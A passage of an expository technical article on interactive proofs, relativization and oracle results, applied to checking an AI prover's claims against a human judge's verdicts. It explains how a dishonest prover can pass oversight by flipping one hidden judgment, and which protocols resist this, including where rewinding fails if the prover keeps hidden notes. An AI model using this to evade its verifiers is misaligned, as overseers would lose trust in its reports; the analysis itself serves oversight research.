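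2. Each exam now has to propose a slot for every exam within about $t/2$ lines of it, as well as for itself. The new constraints correspond to walks of $t$ steps through the graph. Each one compares the proposals at the two ends of a walk, and fails if they conflict or break any of the old constraints they cover. In an expander, a walk is about as likely to cross a failing constraint as $t$ independent picks would be. Dinur proves that this step multiplies a small unsat value by at least a constant times $\sqrt{t}$.

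3. Each value is now a long list of slots, and without a further step the lists would grow in every round. Dinur replaces each constraint with a group of small constraints on short values. For this she uses the Long Code, which records what every possible yes/no function would output on a given string. A string of five bits needs about 4.3 billion positions, so the method is affordable only because the size of a single constraint doesn't grow with the system. This step costs another constant factor.

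Choosing $t$ large enough makes up for the losses in the other two steps and still doubles the unsat value.

A dishonest prover's entries for different exams could list different slots for the same exam. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, call these slots each exam's "opinions" about its neighbours. Dinur's proof combines the most popular opinions into one timetable. Like every timetable, this one has a clash. A walk that crosses the clash is reasonably likely to start and end at exams that share the popular opinion, and the new constraint for that walk then fails.

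Interactive proofs can create distance in a similar way. In the protocol from *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the prover splits long computations into many shorter ones, of which perhaps only one is false, and sends checksums of the computer's intermediate states. Either the checksums disagree with the true states in many places, or they commit the prover to one particular set of states, and a further check on that set fails. In both cases the true states are far from passing the combined test, so the verifier can continue with a small sample.

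### Local and arithmetic checkability

Long computations break up into small constraints because each step changes very little. If we write the computer's memory as a row of symbols, with a new row for every time step, each symbol depends only on the three nearest symbols in the row above. The whole table is therefore correct exactly when every window two rows high and three columns wide is correct.

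Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani turned this observation into an axiom called local checkability. As Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization*, state it, every kind of claim in NP has a polynomial-time checker $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for a claim $x$ of length $n$,

$$x \text{ is true} \iff \text{some proof } \pi \text{ passes } V\text{'s check number } r \text{ for every } r = 1,\dots,p(n).$$

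The proof has $p(n)$ bits, and each check reads only $O(\log n)$ bits of $x$ and $\pi$ (at most a fixed multiple of $\log n$).

Impagliazzo and colleagues propose a weaker axiom, arithmetic checkability, to capture what arithmetization uses. It requires a family of polynomials $f$ with integer coefficients such that

$$x \text{ is true} \iff f(x,y)\neq 0 \text{ for some string } y \text{ of 0s and 1s}.$$

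The length of $y$ and the degree of $f$ must be at most polynomial in $n$, and $f$ must be computable in polynomial time at all integer points, not just 0/1 inputs.

Local checkability implies arithmetic checkability. A check that reads $c\log_2 n$ bits has at most $n^c$ possible inputs, so the products that gave a table's low-degree extension turn the check into a short polynomial that equals 1 when the check passes and 0 when it fails. Multiplying the polynomials for all the checks gives $f$, so anyone with a complete list of small checks can construct $f$ mechanically.

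The two axioms differ once computations may query an oracle. Local checkability then holds only if every answer the oracle gives, yes or no, has a short proof, possibly with fixed advice for each input length. Arithmetic checkability can hold for arbitrarily powerful oracles, for instance when the oracle's answers also let a computer evaluate a low-degree extension of its answer table. IP = PSPACE follows from arithmetic checkability, but a known theorem about verifiers that question several provers separately does not, so the axiom doesn't account for every result proved with algebraic methods.

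Codes other than polynomials can also work with oracles. Meir notes that his encoding works for formulas that call an oracle, provided the verifier can query an encoded version of the oracle's answer table. *Affine Relativization* defines its oracles as answer tables already encoded with an error-correcting code. Both approaches therefore need an encoded table, but a lawyer who answers questions about clauses provides only the plain one.

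### Does a plain-language argument supply the constraints?

The encoding therefore doesn't have to use polynomials, but all these methods start from an exact list of small constraints, or from a circuit or program that yields one. Radhakrishnan and Sudan treat a system of logic as any efficient algorithm that takes an assertion and some evidence and accepts or rejects. The evidence need not look like an ordinary proof. In one of their examples, a computer turns an assertion that should have a proof of at most 10,000 pages into three enormous integers, and the assertion is true exactly when one of the integers has a divisor between the other two. Even this conversion needs an algorithm that decides what counts as a proof.

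Suppose a company's policy requires a tender for any purchase above $50,000. According to its records, the company paid a supplier $62,000, and the file contains a tender. A short argument concludes from these facts that the purchase complied with the policy.

Some of this consists of small constraints that a machine can check, such as whether 62,000 is more than 50,000, whether the ledger shows the payment and whether the file contains a document labelled "tender".

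The word "tender" occurs twice, once in the policy and once on the document, and may not mean the same thing in both. Meir's rewriting would give each occurrence its own name and add a constraint that the two are equal. For true-or-false variables, a machine checks that constraint by comparing two bits. For "tender", someone has to decide whether an email asking one supplier for a quote is a tender in the policy's sense. If it isn't, the conclusion doesn't follow, even though each sentence looks acceptable by itself.

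The list of constraints may also be incomplete, because a plain-language argument seldom states everything its conclusion depends on. Another page of the policy might forbid purchases from directors' relatives, for example, and then every constraint drawn from the argument could hold while the conclusion is false. Local checkability requires that the claim be true if and only if all the checks pass.

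One could try to keep the constraints and let a person decide each one. For example, a lawyer could check each of the 19,900 pairs of clauses in a 200-clause contract for conflicts. The walking step of Dinur's method might still work, since it mostly checks several old constraints together. The third step would not, because it needs each constraint written as a circuit that gives the right verdict on every possible combination of values. With two exams and three slots there are nine combinations, and a person could judge them all in a minute. With two clauses of 100 words each, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{800}$ combinations, and the lawyer's verdict on the actual clauses settles only one.

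## What checking power is lost when a step rests on human judgment?

If the formula behind a claim includes a person's judgment, the sumcheck protocol fails at its last step, when the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at a random point.

### A formula with a person in it

Suppose nobody has written down the second half of the alarm rule. Instead, an inspector decides whether a given combination of backup alarm and generator is acceptable. Write $A(x_2,x_3)$ for the inspector's verdict, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The rule is now

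$$(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } A(x_2,x_3),$$

and its polynomial is

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\bigl[1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\bigr]\cdot\tilde A(x_2,x_3),$$

where $\tilde A$ is the multilinear extension of the inspector's verdicts.

Suppose also that the inspector would accept every combination except a backup alarm without a generator. These verdicts agree with the old rule, so there are still four satisfying assignments, and a prover who knows the verdicts can send the same messages as before. At the end, the verifier needs $\tilde A(5,10)$ to compute $g(7,5,10)$. But the inspector can judge only four combinations of alarm and generator, and (5, 10) is not one of them.

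The value does exist:

$$\tilde A(5,10)=36\,A(0,0)-40\,A(0,1)-45\,A(1,0)+50\,A(1,1)=46.$$

All four verdicts contribute to the value. If the inspector changed the verdict on (1, 0) from 0 to 1, the value would drop from 46 to 1. The verifier can ask for all four verdicts here, but for a judge whose questions are $n$ bits long, the value is a weighted sum of $2^n$ verdicts. Unless one of the coordinates is 0 or 1, every weight is nonzero, so a verifier that skips even one question can't know the value.

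If a lawyer judges 100-word clauses drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the value combines the lawyer's verdicts on all $10^{400}$ possible clauses, nearly all of which are gibberish. The value exists as long as the lawyer would give a definite verdict on each clause.

The lawyer can't find the value at a point between two clauses without judging every clause, because the only value consistent with the lawyer's verdicts is a weighted sum of all of them. The prover could supply the value, but a dishonest prover would supply whichever one makes its false claim pass. The verifier can't check the prover's value by running sumcheck on the weighted sum, because it would then need the value of $\tilde A$ at another random point.

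### Results that hold for every oracle

A relativizing result is a theorem that stays true when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, that an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The argument is that a human judge looks like an oracle to everyone else, so a theorem that holds for every oracle also holds for whatever function the judge's judgments follow, even if nobody can describe that function.

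Some proof procedures pass this test. To prove a claim that depends on a few judgments, the prover can list the questions and their answers, and the verifier can ask the judge the same questions. Arthur's tasting test also passes, because it doesn't use any information about how Marla tells the drinks apart.

IP = PSPACE does not hold relative to every oracle, and complexity theorists had evidence of this before they proved the theorem. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay introduced oracles into the subject in 1975, when they found one oracle that makes P equal to NP (P is the class of claims a computer can decide in polynomial time) and another that makes them different. A proof method that works relative to every oracle therefore cannot settle whether P = NP. Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues recount in *Relativization* that many researchers came to regard any question whose answer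 changes with the oracle in this way as out of reach.

One of these questions was whether interactive proofs can handle claims like "no peaceful seating exists". In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recalls that in 1986 he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle for which some such claims have no interactive proof. They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. Three years later, he and three others disproved the conjecture.

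Hartmanis and colleagues explain why the polynomial method does not carry over to oracles. The method requires each step of a computation to depend only on a few nearby symbols, a property they call coherence. Ordinary computations have this property, but a step that consults an oracle depends on the whole question, and no small table of rules connects the question to its answer.

### One answer decides the claim

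*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proves that IP is smaller than PSPACE for almost every oracle. "Almost every" means with probability 1 if a fair coin decides the oracle's answer to each question.

The proof uses the claim that, among the $2^n$ questions of length $n$, the number answered "yes" is odd. A computer with access to the oracle can decide this using very little memory, by going through the questions and tracking whether the count of "yes" answers so far is odd or even. An interactive verifier has time for only $n^c$ questions, for some fixed $c$. With $n=100$ and $c=3$, it asks at most a million of the more than $10^{30}$ questions, so on average it asks any particular one with probability less than $10^{-24}$.

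Now compare two worlds:

1. In the first, the number of yeses is odd. The claim is true, and the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability above 2/3.
2. The second differs only in the answer to one question $q$, which the verifier almost never asks. The number of yeses is now even, so the claim is false.
3. A cheating prover in the second world sends exactly the messages that the honest prover would have sent in the first. The verifier sees no difference unless it asks $q$.
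4. The verifier therefore still accepts with probability above 1/3, which is more than the soundness condition allows.

Every verifier fails in at least one of the two worlds. Nearly all possible sets of answers can be paired this way, so for large $n$ every verifier fails on more than a third of them. A verifier is correct for the whole oracle only if it succeeds at every length $n$, which has probability zero.

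The same argument applies at a much smaller scale. Suppose a claim is true and depends on $N$ answers, and changing any one of them would make it false. If the verifier asks at most $T$ questions, there is at least one of the $N$ that it asks with probability no more than $T/N$. Its completeness $c$ and soundness error $s$ must then satisfy

$$c-s\le \frac{T}{N}.$$

The claim that a particular expert would accept all 10,000 statements in the report is false if the expert would reject even one. A verifier that always accepts a true claim, and accepts a false one with probability at most 1%, must ask the expert about at least 9,900 statements. A reader working alone would have to check just as many, so no conversation with a prover can reduce the number. If a short formula gave the verdicts instead of the expert, 14 rounds of sumcheck would be enough to establish exactly how many statements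 are acceptable.

### Claims that nothing is wrong

A prover can show that a contract contains an unfair clause by pointing to the clause, and the verifier then needs only one opinion from the lawyer. No single clause can prove the opposite claim, that no clause is unfair. That claim belongs to coNP, the class of claims that have a short disproof whenever they are false. Many of the assurances people want from oversight have this form, such as the assurance that a company's records contain no breach of the law.

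Chang and colleagues proved that, for almost every oracle, some coNP claims have no interactive proof. They grouped the questions to the oracle into blocks and considered the claim that no block consists entirely of yeses. The simpler claim that no question gets a yes wouldn't work, because it is practically always false when coin flips decide the answers. For $n=100$ there are $2^{50}$ blocks of 50 questions each. The claim about blocks is true for about 37% of oracles, and for roughly another 37% exactly one block makes it false. The verifier is very unlikely to find that block alone, and a dishonest prover won't point it out.

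Merlin could convince Arthur that no peaceful seating existed because they both had the list of quarrels. If they instead had only a herald who looks at a complete seating and announces whether it would be peaceful, Merlin might know that the herald would reject every seating, but he could not prove it to Arthur.

Questioning several provers separately doesn't help either. Chang and colleagues extended their result to proofs with several provers, which can establish more than PSPACE when there are no oracles.

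### The gap disappears

A small change in the definition of an interactive proof brings all of PSPACE back. In the class that Chang and colleagues call IPP, the verifier must accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false claims with probability below 1/2. The two probabilities may be as close together as they like, whereas IP requires a fixed gap, for instance between 2/3 and 1/3. Chang and colleagues proved that

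$$\mathrm{IPP}^A=\mathrm{PSPACE}^A\quad\text{for every oracle } A,$$

where the superscript means that all parties can query $A$.

The proof uses a halving scheme much like the failed attempt to check the alarm count without polynomials. Suppose the prover claims that a computation of $2^{100}$ steps ends in "accept". The verifier asks for the state of the computer's memory at the halfway point, picks one half at random, and asks for the halfway point of that half. After 100 rounds, one step is left. The verifier checks it directly, querying the oracle once if the step requires it.

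If the claim is false, at least one of the two halves is wrong in every round, so the verifier has at least a $2^{-100}$ chance of reaching a wrong step. It therefore accepts a true claim with certainty and a false one with probability at most $1-2^{-100}$. To move these probabilities to either side of 1/2, the verifier rejects slightly less than half the time without asking anything. It then accepts true claims with probability $\tfrac12+2^{-102}$ and false ones with probability below 1/2.

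This meets the definition, but such a verifier is useless in practice because it would have to repeat the halving about $2^{100}$ times to have a good chance of noticing a false claim. Without oracles, IPP and IP are the same class, because polynomials can turn the tiny gap into a large one. When a claim depends on an oracle, the verifier can keep the tiny gap but in general cannot widen it.

### Reading only part of a proof

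The PCP theorem allows a verifier to check a suitably encoded proof by reading a fixed number of bits. But Fortnow constructed an oracle relative to which, for any fixed $k$, some claims in NP have no encoded proof that a verifier could check by reading only $n^k$ bits.

The claims assert that the oracle answers yes to some question of a given length. Suppose the questions are 100 bits long. The natural proof is the question itself, and a verifier that reads all 100 bits can put it to the oracle. If the verifier may read only ten bits of an encoded proof, those bits can take 1,024 values, so for any given coin tosses there are at most 1,024 lists of questions it could ask. There are about $10^{30}$ possible questions, and the one with a yes is almost certainly on none of those lists. An encoding with large distance can't help, because the verifier needs the whole question to ask it.

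Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, ruled out even modest savings in checking claims about a random oracle. For some claims with written proofs that take $t$ steps to check, the number of proof bits the verifier reads must grow as fast as $t$, even if the verifier can query the oracle far more than $t$ times. For some $t$-step computations that need no written proof, the verifier's running time must grow as fast as $t$, so it gains little over running the computation itself. Both results also cover conversations in which the prover sends long messages and the verifier samples a few bits of each.

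Chiesa and Liu had a practical reason to study this. Cryptographers often need proofs about computations that use hash functions, which condense data into short fingerprints, and they have put much effort into designing hash functions with small arithmetic circuits. This work would be unnecessary if proofs could treat the hash function as a black box. The theorems are strong evidence that proofs have to use the function's internal structure, and nobody can provide such a structure for a lawyer's judgment.

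### Provers with limited computing power

All these results require soundness against provers with unlimited computing power. The proof systems in commercial use, for example on blockchains, are secure only against provers who can't break certain cryptography. In exchange, the verifier can check a computation of $t$ steps in time that grows only with a power of $\log t$. An AI system also has limited computing power, so one might hope that cryptography would make up for the missing formula.

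*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for some computations of $t$ steps that query a random oracle, the verifier has to ask a number of questions proportional to $t$. This remains true even if the prover and verifier can interact over many rounds and the prover has limited computing power.

The proof again flips one answer, but now the cheating prover must also work within a limit on computing power. Barbara and colleagues choose a computation whose result depends on about $t$ answers and is reversed by flipping one particular answer. When the claim is false, the cheating prover runs the honest prover's program and gives it the oracle's answers, with that one answer flipped. Its messages are then the ones the honest prover would send if the claim were true. This takes no more computation than honest proving, so a limit that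 allows the honest prover also allows the cheating one.

If a computation queries the oracle $t$ times, the verifier can always manage with $t$ questions. The prover writes down every answer that the computation uses, and the verifier checks each one with the oracle. The computation with these answers filled in no longer needs an oracle, so an ordinary proof system can handle the rest. Guan and colleagues start their protocol with the same substitution. If a computation of a billion steps needs a lawyer's judgment 50 times, the verifier needs 50 opinions and can leave the other steps to the proof system. Checking power is therefore lost only on the judgments themselves, though these are most of the work for a contract in which every passage needs one.

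### Giving the verifier the missing values

Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization*, asked in 2008 what it would take to make IP = PSPACE true again in the presence of an oracle. Their answer is to let the verifier query a low-degree extension $\tilde A$ of the oracle $A$. They proved that

$$\mathrm{PSPACE}^{A}\subseteq \mathrm{IP}^{\tilde A}$$

for every oracle $A$ and every low-degree extension $\tilde A$ of it. In general, a theorem that every claim in class $\mathcal C$ also belongs to class $\mathcal D$ algebrizes if $\mathcal C^{A}\subseteq\mathcal D^{\tilde A}$ always holds.

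The proof changes very little in the original protocol, since the verifier needs $\tilde A$ only in the last step. In the inspector's case, the verifier asks for $\tilde A(5,10)$, gets 46 and computes $g(7,5,10)=-23\times46$, which is 53 modulo 101. The lying prover had claimed 13, so the verifier rejects.

Access to the extension is a remarkable power. Aaronson and Wigderson point out, crediting Ali Juma and colleagues, that a single query to the multilinear extension can count all the yeses at once:

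$$\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}A(x)=2^n\,\tilde A\bigl(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12\bigr).$$

Modulo 101, the number 1/2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102. The inspector's extension has the value 26 at (51, 51). Multiplying by 4 gives 104, which is 3 modulo 101, and the inspector accepts three combinations. Over a large enough field, the verifier could learn from one such query how many of $10^{30}$ questions have the answer yes, and so whether that number is odd, but no expert can answer a query like this.

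The prover could supply the values of $\tilde A$, and there are tests that catch a prover whose answers don't come from a low-degree polynomial. But a dishonest prover can change one entry in the judge's table of verdicts and use the extension of the altered table. This extension is also a low-degree polynomial, so it passes the tests. The verifier could compare it with the judge's answers on ordinary questions, but they differ on only one question.

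In Aaronson and Wigderson's theorem, the claims may refer only to the judge's ordinary answers, and only the verifier queries the extension. They did not know how to prove the result for claims that also refer to the extension. Such a claim could, for example, pick out single digits of the extension's values and so destroy their polynomial structure. Fortnow had earlier avoided this problem by taking an arbitrary oracle, adding the values of its multilinear extension written out in bits, then adding the extension of those bits, and so on without end. For an oracle built this way, $\mathrm{IP}^A=\mathrm{PSPACE}^A$.

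Barbara and colleagues note that efficient arguments against limited provers exist for some special oracles, such as random low-degree polynomials and oracles that digitally sign their answers. Nobody can change just one answer of a low-degree polynomial oracle, because two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere. A lawyer could also sign opinions, which a prover could then show to any number of verifiers, but the lawyer would still have to give each opinion once.

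### People are not random functions

An obvious objection is that human judgments aren't random. A lawyer who finds a clause fair will usually still find it fair if the commas are moved. Nor does anyone need to know whether the number of clauses the lawyer would accept is odd. Fortnow himself warns against reading much into random oracles. A random oracle contains an enormous amount of information, which theorists can design a claim to exploit.

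However, his warning is about a different inference. Charles Bennett and John Gill had conjectured that whatever holds for almost every oracle also holds without one. IP = PSPACE refutes this, as Chang and colleagues emphasize. A person overseeing an AI system wants to know about claims that do depend on an oracle, so the relevant world for them is the one with the oracle.

Hartmanis and colleagues raise a related doubt about separations like the one between IP and PSPACE. These separations depend on a difference in access, since the PSPACE machine can make exponentially many queries and the verifier only polynomially many. For someone studying the true relation between the two classes, that difference may be an artifact of the model. In oversight, though, the difference is real, because a long document rests on more judgments than anyone will pay for.

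The flipping argument doesn't need randomness either. It only requires that the verifier cannot rule out a single exception in an unknown place. The expert who accepts 9,999 statements out of 10,000 is highly predictable, but the verifier still has to ask about nearly all of them. Such an exception is a natural worry with a dishonest prover, who may have written the document and chosen where to put the exception.

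The objection is stronger when judgments follow a pattern that the verifier can learn because, as Chiesa and Liu observe, a verifier that could learn the oracle from a few questions could replace it with a program and use the ordinary methods. Their impossibility results extend beyond perfect randomness. The one for written proofs still holds for distributions within about 12% of uniform, where 0% means identical and 100% means no overlap. Human judgments are surely much further from uniform than that, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Chiesa and Liu also leave open which property of an oracle makes non-trivial proofs impossible, so nobody can test a panel of lawyers for it.

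One way to use such a pattern is to train a neural network to predict the lawyer's verdicts. The network is a circuit, so a prover can use sumcheck to show that the network accepts every clause of a contract. This doesn't show that the lawyer would accept every clause, because the network and the lawyer may disagree on some, and a dishonest prover has an incentive to look for those clauses.

Requiring results to relativize is a rule of thumb for cases where a person's judgment is the final standard. If the verifier is a program that can check a mathematical answer, other methods are available. Guan and colleagues mention models that learn to give an answer together with an interactive proof of it, for problems that already have such proofs. Someone may also find a useful protocol for human judges that doesn't relativize, which would be welcome because methods that don't relativize are often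 more powerful.

Passing the test is not enough to make a protocol work, either. Giving the prover and the verifier the same oracle accounts for the limits of human intuition, but it assumes that the prover can find out what the judge would say about anything. A real AI system can only predict the judge's answers. It may also rely on hunches that it can't break down into steps, and the shared oracle doesn't account for those.

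There is no theorem about human judges in particular, but the results leave two ways forward. One is to keep a single prover and identify a property of the judgments, or of how a computation uses them, that rules out the flipping argument. For instance, Chen and colleagues study computations whose result survives a small share of wrong answers. The other is to add a second prover who benefits from pointing out the flipped answer, as in debate, which reaches all of PSPACE with any oracle.

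## What structure in the judgments would bring the power back?

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen and colleagues presented protocols that check a single prover even when the computation relies on an oracle. The protocols require either that the result stay the same when a small share of the judgments are wrong, or that the judgments follow a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point. The impossibility theorems rely on a prover flipping one judgment, but the prover gains nothing from that under either condition. One flip is too few to change the result in the first case, and in the second, two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere.

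### Results that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues describe a computation as a circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, with extra gates that each send a question to the oracle. A computation with $\ell$ of these extra gates is $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most $\varepsilon\ell$ of the answers it receives are wrong. A wrong answer can change later questions, so an answer counts as wrong if it differs from the oracle's answer to the question the computation actually reached.

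Suppose an expert judges 10,000 customer complaints, and the computation determines whether more than half are justified. If the expert finds 6,200 justified, reversing the result would take 1,200 changed judgments, so the result holds even if almost 12% of the judgments are wrong. If the expert finds only 5,001 justified, a single changed judgment can reverse it.

The same program can therefore be robust on one set of complaints and fragile on another. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, which excludes even this simple vote. Guan and colleagues require it only on the input at hand. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, require it only when the claim is false, so that a false claim can look true only if at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. This is enough for soundness, which concerns only false claims.

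### Committing to the answers before the check

The protocol for robust computations that uses the fewest resources requires the prover to commit to a record of its work before learning which parts the verifier will check.

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question with its answer. It condenses the list with a hash tree: it hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short value, the root, is left. It sends the root to the verifier.
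2. The prover proves that it knows a list with this root, and that the computation, given the listed answers, asks the listed questions and ends in the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random. For each one the prover reveals the question, the answer and the hashes needed to recompute the root, about 20 of them for a list of a million entries. The verifier recomputes the root and puts the question to the oracle.

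With the answers on the list, the statement in step 2 no longer involves the oracle, so the usual encodings work. Chen and colleagues use Joe Kilian's 1992 method, in which the prover encodes its proof as in the PCP theorem, commits to it with another hash tree, and opens the few positions the verifier reads.

Kilian's method also guarantees that the prover has such a list. Without this guarantee, step 2 would prove almost nothing, because a huge number of lists share any given root and some of them would support the false claim. Once the prover has a particular list, it can't open the root to a different entry unless it finds two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a good hash function.

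If the claim is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the entries are wrong. The chance that all $2/\varepsilon$ random checks miss them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx 13.5\%.$$

More checks reduce the chance quickly:

| $\varepsilon$ | $2/\varepsilon$ checks | Chance they all miss | Checks to miss under 5% | Checks to miss under one in a million |
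|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 10.7% | 14 | 62 |
| 5% | 40 | 12.9% | 59 | 270 |
| 1% | 200 | 13.4% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 13.5% | 2,995 | 13,809 |

These numbers don't depend on $\ell$. At $\varepsilon=5\%$, 59 expert opinions are enough for ten thousand judgments or for ten million. Robustness serves the same purpose as an error-amplifying encoding of a formal proof, because it ensures that a false conclusion forces errors at a large share of the positions the verifier might sample.

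However, the honest prover needs the answers to all $\ell$ questions. Getting each one from the expert would save no expert time, so in practice the prover has to predict them. Suppose it predicts 99% of the expert's answers correctly. The result is still right if $\varepsilon$ is 5%, but a verifier that makes 40 checks will find at least one mismatch, and so reject a true claim, about a third of the time.

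A more tolerant verifier could make 200 checks and accept up to five mismatches. It would reject this honest prover about 2% of the time and accept a prover that gets 5% of its answers wrong about 6% of the time. The number of checks still doesn't depend on $\ell$, but the prover has to predict the expert considerably better than the robustness threshold requires.

### Provers that could break the hash function

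A prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same root. For such provers, Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few positions of a long string and rejects if the string is far from every valid one. Here the string is the true list of questions and answers. If the claim is false, robustness ensures that this list is far from any list that would support the claim.

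The verifier doesn't have the true list, so it asks the prover for the entries it needs. It checks the answers with the oracle, and a GKR proof shows that these are the right questions. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends a checksum for each level of questions, and then the parties repeat the procedure level by level.

This version needs more oracle questions and more computing time. The number of questions grows with the number of levels, and the verifier's computing time grows with $\varepsilon\ell$ times the depth of the circuit. With ten million judgments and $\varepsilon=5\%$, $\varepsilon\ell$ alone is 500,000, so the verifier has to do a lot of arithmetic even though it saves expert opinions.

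Guan and colleagues avoid both the hash function and most of this arithmetic by rewinding the prover, which is possible when the prover is an AI model running on a machine that the verifier controls. The prover computes its list and its encoded proof but sends neither, and the verifier then saves a snapshot of the prover's state. To read any position, the verifier restores the snapshot and asks for that position alone. The prover has no memory of the other questions, so it can't adapt its answer to them. The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

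Guan and colleagues tested this with a classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels of an image. It classifies only 59.4% of random six-pixel views correctly, but the computation runs it on many views of the same image and takes the majority answer. The verifier asked a median of 76 questions with 256 views and 80 with 67 million. In the larger case, its chance of accepting a false claim was below one in a trillion. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count, in which each of the classifier's answers was a table lookup.

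Rewinding also removes the dependence on cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues point out that AI systems are calling these assumptions into question. They cite AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard it is to satisfy logical formulas. The results date from October 2026 and were still under review when Guan and colleagues wrote. If they hold, they also give a much faster method for solving the elliptic-curve problem, whose difficulty secures much of current cryptography.

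All these protocols need a conversation with the prover. Goldwasser and Kalai replace it with a single short proof, which the prover can update as the computation goes on, for instance during a long session with an AI system. The verifier checks the proof with a secret key that hides which answers it will put to the oracle, because a prover that knew this could lie about the others. They also prove that some secrecy or randomness is unavoidable. With short public parameters, a deterministic public check that asks few questions cannot handle all robust computations, and it fails even on a simple majority vote.

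Updating also makes robustness harder to achieve. Even when the final result tolerates many wrong answers, an intermediate state may depend on a single answer, and a proof for that state then has no guarantee.

### Many important tasks are fragile

Every passage in a contract has to be correct. If one clause out of 200 is unfair, a prover can make the contract look acceptable by lying about only one answer. Robustness would then require $\varepsilon$ below 1/200, so the protocol would make $2/\varepsilon$ checks, which is more than 400 and over twice the number of clauses. In an argument of 1,000 steps where one false step is fatal, $\varepsilon$ is below 1/1,000 and the protocol makes more than 2,000 checks, so the verifier would do better to check every step once.

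Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that a few mistakes can overturn doesn't mean much. This is reasonable for a vote on 10,000 complaints. But one clause can ruin a contract, and whether a contract contains such a clause is a meaningful question even though lawyers sometimes get it wrong. The debate protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) relies on a similar condition, the stability of arguments.

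They also suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority. If people err independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of 11 is wrong about 1% of the time. Each step becomes much more reliable, but the chain of 1,000 steps does not become robust, because it now takes 11,000 judgments and six wrong ones on the same step still reverse the conclusion. So $\varepsilon$ is below 6/11,000, and $2/\varepsilon$ is more than 3,600.

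If 11 teams each work through the whole argument and vote on the conclusion, the number is the same, because one wrong judgment in each of six teams is enough to change the result. Random honest mistakes would rarely fall in this pattern, but a dishonest prover would arrange them that way on purpose, and the definition of robustness has to allow for that.

Taking a majority vote also can't correct a mistake that most people share. If a clause misleads nearly every lawyer, the oracle returns the wrong majority verdict and the verifier's checks confirm it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* notes that strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 or climate change can impair people's judgment. Asking more people with the same belief would not help.

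Tasks that are robust because they only count votes have a different problem, which is that the verifier may not need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiment the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. They had also selected 50 images on which the majority was already robust.

A prover is useful when the computation does more than count the answers. Suppose the computation fits a statistical model to 10,000 human ratings and reports whether a particular document scores above a threshold. Suppose also that changing any 500 ratings would not move the document across the threshold. A sample of 59 ratings is far too small to fit the model, but it is enough to check the prover's list, and the proof in step 2 covers the fitting. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust in this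 way, and whether a general theory could show how to create such robustness through redundancy.

### One question to a polynomial

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the computation can be as fragile as it likes and the verifier needs to ask only one question. Take the inspector who accepts every combination except a backup alarm without a generator. Those verdicts match the polynomial

$$\tilde A(x_2,x_3)=1-x_2(1-x_3),$$

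which has degree 2. Suppose a computation asks about $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and the prover falsely claims that the inspector accepts both.

The prover first commits to two polynomials in a new variable $z$. The question polynomial, here $G(z)=(z-1,\,0)$, gives the first question at $z=1$ and the second at $z=2$. The answer polynomial $F$ gives the matching answers. An honest prover would use $F(z)=\tilde A(G(z))=2-z$, which is 1 at $z=1$ and 0 at $z=2$. The lying prover needs 1 at both points, so it might commit to $F(z)=1$. It then proves, again by Kilian's method, that the computation asks the questions in $G$ and accepts when it gets the answers in $F$.

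Next the verifier picks a random field element $u$, say 7 modulo 101. The prover must reveal $G(7)=(6,0)$ and $F(7)=1$, with a proof that both values match its commitments. The verifier asks the oracle for $\tilde A(6,0)$, which is $-5$, or 96 modulo 101. This differs from $F(7)$, so the verifier rejects.

The false polynomial can agree with $\tilde A(G(z))$ at only a few points because both have low degree. If the computation has size $S$ and the oracle has degree $d$, their degrees are at most $S\cdot d$. Over a field with at least $2^\lambda$ elements, the prover therefore escapes with probability at most

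$$\frac{S\cdot d}{2^\lambda},$$

apart from the tiny chance that it breaks the cryptography. For a computation with a million questions, $d=100$ and $\lambda=128$, this is about 3 in $10^{31}$.

Chen and colleagues state the protocol for an oracle that takes a single field element. This is too narrow to be useful, because a yes-or-no oracle asked $2^m$ different questions gives one of its two answers at least $2^{m-1}$ times, and a polynomial in one variable can do that only if it is constant or has degree at least $2^{m-1}$. The same argument works if the oracle takes several field elements and the prover commits to one polynomial for each, as in the inspector's case.

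### Answers at points that nobody can judge

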